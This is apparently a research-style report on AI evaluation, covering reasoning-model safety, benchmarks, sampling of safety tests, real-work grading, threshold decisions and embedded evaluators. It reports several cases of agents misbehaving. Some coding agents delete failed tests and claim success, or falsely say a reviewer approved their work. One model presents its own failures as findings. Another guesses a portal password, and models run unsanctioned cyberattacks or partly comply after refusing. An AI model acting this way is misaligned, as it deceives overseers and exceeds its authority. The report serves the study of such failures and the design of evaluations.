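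Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* that training a model to reason can weaken its safety. Their starkest example is R1-Onevision, a small open model made by training Qwen2.5-VL to reason. On a benchmark of image-based attacks, R1-Onevision produced harmful content for 69 per cent of requests, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

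The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A request counts as a failure if any of three attempts produces an unsafe response. If attempts are independent and all requests are equally hard, the failure rates for a single attempt are about 32 and 7 per cent. Unsafe text in the reasoning also counts, even if the final answer is a refusal, which gives a reasoning model more chances to fail. But the scoring alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

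The damage seems to be reversible. Ghosal and colleagues used a safety model to monitor the reasoning and insert a short reminder to think safely whenever a step looked dangerous. For R1-Onevision, the rate fell from 69 to 6 per cent. Across several models, accuracy on visual mathematics stayed at about 63.5 per cent. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough, which fits the finding of *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) that whether a model will refuse is largely determined by the time its reasoning begins. Cutting the reasoning short helped much less and lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

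Zhou and colleagues ran four models both with and without reasoning, and reasoning reduced the rate of harm in all four. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, the rate fell by three quarters. Each comparison is between two settings of the same trained model, so the results don't show what the training did, but they are evidence against the idea that reasoning is generally bad for safety.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that reasons better is more likely to solve a puzzle that hides a harmful request and then answer the request, but it is also better at finding a hazard that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues tested hidden requests, and two open reasoning models did 3 to 4 points worse than comparable models without reasoning training. GPT-5.1, also a reasoning model, did best of all 19 models, so a model can reason well and still refuse reliably. The evidence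 that reasoning training weakens safety comes from small open models, and it would be a mistake to assume the same of leading models without testing them.

### Dangerous knowledge that depends on images

How much harm a model could do by complying with harmful requests depends on the knowledge it can supply. Some laboratory knowledge is visual, so a text-only test can miss it. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to test for such knowledge. Its 322 questions combine text and images and focus on troubleshooting experiments, including practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab. The test leaves out openly hazardous material. Expert virologists answered some of the questions so that models' results could be compared with theirs.

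For a time it was the hardest test of its kind in common use. The research group Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined three common tests and described the other two as largely saturated. Models have since outscored experts on this test too. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. The test can still distinguish better models from worse ones, since almost half the marks remain, but comparing models with experts no longer adds information.

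Some developers leave out the questions that need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes 172 such questions, out of 279 by its count, and warns that its results don't apply to the full test. A score on the remaining 107 questions therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 52.0 per cent. The report also notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

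SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 longer biology tasks with tools, and found that the model sometimes did part of the work despite refusing. On one task, it fully or partly refused in 23 per cent of runs, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On another, every run contained a refusal, yet some runs met many of the task's criteria. A scorer that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have marked these runs safe. The scorer needs to examine everything the agent produces, including files and tool calls made after the refusal.

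### Choosing among 3,000 cases

Suppose the maintenance company wants to test 50 harmful aims, each framed in 4 ways and delivered through the user's message, a photograph or a tool result, at 5 points in a run, from the first call to the 190th. That makes 50 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 cases. At $3.50 a run, testing each case once would cost $10,500, and running each case five times would cost $52,500. Adding a harmless version of each case would double both figures. The runs also need an environment sealed off from real systems, because agents attacked real systems during tests in 2026.

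Dropping a factor to save money is risky. A company that tested only Qwen2.5-VL-7B might conclude that the carrier makes no difference and then miss a 50-point effect in its next model. It is better to keep every factor and run a balanced sample, as Wang and colleagues do in a smaller version of their benchmark meant for routine checks.

A sample of 300 cases can be very well balanced:

1. Put the 50 aims in random order.
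2. Make a list of 60 rows, cycling through the 4 framings, the 3 carriers and the 5 points at the same time. Because 4, 3 and 5 have no common factor, each of the 60 combinations appears exactly once.
3. Give the first aim rows 1 to 6, the second aim rows 7 to 12, and so on, returning to row 1 after every tenth aim.

Every aim then occurs with all four framings, at all five points, and twice with each carrier. Every combination of framing, carrier and point occurs with five different aims. If a case fails, the company can look for the cause by testing the case's nine neighbours, which each differ from it in only one of framing, carrier or point. As with flagged transcripts, these extra runs don't belong in the overall failure rate.

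If none of the 300 cases fails, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, for the same reason that an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row to show 99 per cent reliability. With no failures in *n* independent runs, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the failure rate at which an agent would still pass every run 5 per cent of the time. It is close to 3/*n*. If the agent handled 10,000 similar cases a year, a rate of 1 per cent would allow about 100 failures. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

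The formula assumes independent runs, but these 300 share only 50 aims. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the aim, the company effectively has only 50 observations, and the upper limit is 5.8 per cent. Restarting many cases from the same saved run is a quick way to reach call 190, but it creates a similar problem.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample, drawn in the same proportions. The company has left 2,700 of its 3,000 cases untested, and an attacker won't choose among them at random. If 30 of the 3,000 always fail, random testing gives a failure rate of 1 per cent, but an attacker who finds one of the 30 can use it every time. The company should also pay someone to hunt for failures, and report the length and findings of that search separately from the failure rate.

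## Comparing test results with real work and using them in decisions

In November 2026, METR reported a 50 per cent time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents finish the work that the company's own researchers give them. Agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March, the rates were 23 and 13 per cent.

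Applying METR's formula to these rates gives a rough 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours, and METR's horizon is about 12 times as long. The estimate comes from a curve through 46 per cent at 2.8 hours and 35 per cent at 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. On these figures, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's, but the March estimate is shaky because it falls well outside the two ranges.

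### Why the figures aren't directly comparable

METR picks self-contained tasks that a program can check, whereas OpenAI's researchers delegate whatever they like. Their agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. If half the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, the overall success rate would be 52 per cent. If monitoring grew to four fifths, the rate would rise to 68 per cent even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Such changes could also lower the success rate, if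 researchers who trust their agents more give them harder work.

METR's and OpenAI's hours may also measure different things. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a human. The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR has in mind. At that ratio, a 27-hour task would take an expert 2.7 hours. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how fast its own experts work, this difference could account for most of the twelvefold gap.

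OpenAI also defines success differently. It explained its method in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report of the series. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks produced 28 successes, 32 failures and 40 uncertain outcomes, the reported success rate would be 47 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28 to 68 per cent. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single trend.

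### Do benchmarks overstate ability?

Naam thinks benchmark scores greatly overstate how well agents do real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores put these lengths at about 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He blames the gap on evaluators, who tend to choose clear-cut problems over messy real work. He also finds that the gap is growing, and concludes that forecasters should rely on data from inside the companies now that some of it is public.

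Naam's evidence comes from AI research, the work that matters most to forecasts of rapid AI progress. But part of the gap may again come from whether experts' or newcomers' hours are counted. If experts work ten times as fast as newcomers, adjusting for that would shrink his gaps to about three- or fourfold.

An 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose one request in ten is impossible because the researcher forgot to attach a file. To reach 80 per cent overall, the agent has to succeed on 89 per cent of the rest. On METR's curve with *b* = 0.6, this cuts the 80 per cent horizon by 55 per cent, but the 50 per cent horizon by only 23 per cent. If one request in five is impossible, the agent has no 80 per cent horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and says his conclusions hold across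 the plausible adjustments.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. AISI found that with a larger token limit, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

This doesn't explain the low success rates at OpenAI, though. If benchmarks with capped budgets give horizons that are too short, the gap between benchmarks and real work is even wider than Naam thinks. OpenAI also doesn't seem to ration its researchers' use of agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

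More compute may also do little for open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two shadow evaluations from August 2026, in which agents had thousands of dollars and six days. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. The researchers behind the original studies rejected both agents' papers, but these reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

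Naam and AISI are measuring different things. AISI's result shows what an agent can do with a clear goal, a way to check its work and plenty of tokens, which is what matters for judging how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI's figures show what agents achieve with the requests that busy people write, which is better evidence of how much they speed up research. The maintenance company needs evidence like OpenAI's, because its technicians will send blurred photographs and forget to mention relevant details, such as a pump replaced last year.

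### Epoch AI's test on its own work

One way to narrow the gap between test results and real work is to give agents real tasks and grade them as employees. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score is the share of rubric items that the output meets, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

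In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch published a new round in November, testing six models and grading their work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

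A model can score 82 per cent even if most of its work needs fixing. If a task has ten rubric items and the model has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 14 per cent of the time. But Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, so the finding that no model met the standard on any task is weak evidence of how much of Epoch's work AI can already do. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

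The 17-point gap between the top two models is harder to explain, because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time. User reports suggest one reason for the gap. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Benchmark tasks state their requirements, whereas an Epoch employee has to pick up the house style from examples. Epoch could test this explanation by adding the unstated expectations to the instructions and rerunning both models. If the gap closed, a company with very clear instructions might have little reason to prefer Fable.

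Hand grading was probably worth the effort. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model judge might have given much higher marks.

### Misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions

Records of ordinary use can also show how often agents mislead the people they work for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a model judge to look for overselling and monitor evasion in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Overselling means giving a false or overconfident account of the work. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without the user's permission. The judge rated a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product.

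| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own staff | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user it had converted the tests. In other sessions, agents claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work when it hadn't.

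Each behaviour's rate is about 2 per cent in SWE-chat alone and about 1 per cent across both sources. False alarms probably don't explain most of the SWE-chat cases. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest sessions, it would have flagged about 36 of Transluce's own sessions for overselling, but it flagged only about four. The two groups may have used different models, given their agents different permissions or worked on different things, and we can't tell from the data which mattered. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

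The big advantage of data from real use over a test is that the agent has no test to recognise. But the data covers only the tasks people chose to delegate, and a judge can't catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript. The data is also poor evidence about rare dangers, since an agent that would misuse a customer's door codes may never see any in 8,600 coding sessions.

The maintenance company can learn more from a pilot if it randomly splits 1,000 repairs into two equal groups. In one group, the technician sees the agent's diagnosis before starting. In the other, the agent still makes a diagnosis, but nobody sees it until the repair is finished. The company then compares repair times and repeat visits between the groups. This measures whether the agent helps technicians, which a test of the agent alone can't do. *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (Chen et al., October 2026)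 cites a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools made software developers slower, contrary to expectations.

### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take certain precautions. OpenAI's *deep research* lists two such levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks by automating whole cyber operations or the exploitation of security flaws, and OpenAI must then add security controls and safeguards against misuse. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack. OpenAI must then halt development until it has safeguards that meet the standard for that level.

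On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. About 85 per cent of the computing power they lost went to other models, so the restriction slowed work on Astra much more than it slowed training as a whole.

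On 1 December, AISI published outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and AISI says this supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The test supports some parts of the rating better than others:

| Question | What AISI found | What remains untested |
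|---|---|---|
| Can the models work without help? | They succeeded unaided | Getting in from outside, since a set-up error gave them extra starting access |
| Can they find new flaws? | The network had no planted way in, and both models did original security research | Other targets, such as military or industrial systems |
| Would an attack be practical? | GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 | Networks whose defenders respond during an attack |
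| Could a member of the public do this? | Nothing, because AISI switched the safeguards off | How well the safeguards hold |

The last row matters most for release. A Critical rating means the release decision depends on the safeguards, and a test with the safeguards off provides no evidence about them. A developer also needs to know what the model will do unprompted. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

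AISI didn't need to allow for poor elicitation here, because the models succeeded. When a model falls short, evaluators need to allow a margin for it. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model solves 45 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 38 per cent with 40 million tokens, and its score, like the equipment agent's, is rising by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. It might reach 48 per cent with 400 million tokens, and a better harness might add more, so the developer shouldn't report that the model is below the threshold.

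A decision about whether to trust an agent should instead err toward underestimating its ability. If the maintenance company wants to let the agent order parts without a technician's approval, it should use the lower bound of the confidence interval, measured at the budget it will actually pay for.

Some measurements are too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that, by October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible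 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times, just below the twofold threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An estimated range of 1.3 to 3 can't settle whether it has. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A developer could avoid some of this dispute by stating in advance whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. The top of the range is the safer choice for a serious danger.

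### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check claims like Anthropic's without access to the company's data. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal.

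On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

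| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
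| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

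Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. The narrow scopes let each organisation examine its question in depth, but four favourable reports would not amount to a finding that OpenAI is safe.

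Chen and colleagues argue that independence also depends on funding, freedom from retaliation and access to the models' full reasoning, since leading developers now release only summaries. They want companies to build ties with independent evaluators, and they want businesses that use agents to share what happens in practice. They ask leaderboard operators to improve their reporting and show what evaluations cost, and they ask funders to support higher standards of validity. They recommend evaluating agents in public services continuously from the first day. They also want evaluators from more disciplines, because agreement between evaluators using different methods is stronger evidence than another run of the same test.

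### A one-page report

A short standard report would let readers compare evaluations and see the limits of the evidence. The last column shows what the maintenance company might write, with invented results. The company should write "not tested" for anything it didn't check rather than omit the row.

| Item | What to report | Equipment agent |
|---|---|---|
| System and harness | Model version, reasoning effort, tools, memory and instructions | Named model at high effort, with web search, code and a cropping tool |
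| Budget and curve | Scores at several limits, cost, and whether the curve is still rising | 5% at 2.5 million tokens, 30% at 10 million and 38% at 40 million, still rising; $6.50 a run at the top limit |
| Tasks and image controls | Where the tasks came from, and scores without the images | 40 machines from job records; 30% with photographs, 55% with descriptions, 10% with neither |
| Repeats and intervals | Runs per task, uncertainty, and consistency | Five runs each; 38%, with a 95% interval of 25 to 51; nine machines solved every time |
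| Scorer error | Error rates in both directions, from a hand-checked sample | Fails 16% of correct diagnoses and passes 5% of wrong ones; corrected score 42% |
| Transcripts read | How many, who chose them, and how | A program searched all 200; two people read 36, chosen at random or for surprising results |
| Incidents | Cheating, leaks, harm, and faults in the set-up | In one run, the agent guessed the password to a manufacturer's portal |
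| Untested conditions | Settings, users and attacks outside the test, and any redacted evidence | No video or outdoor machines; 2,700 of 3,000 safety cases not run |
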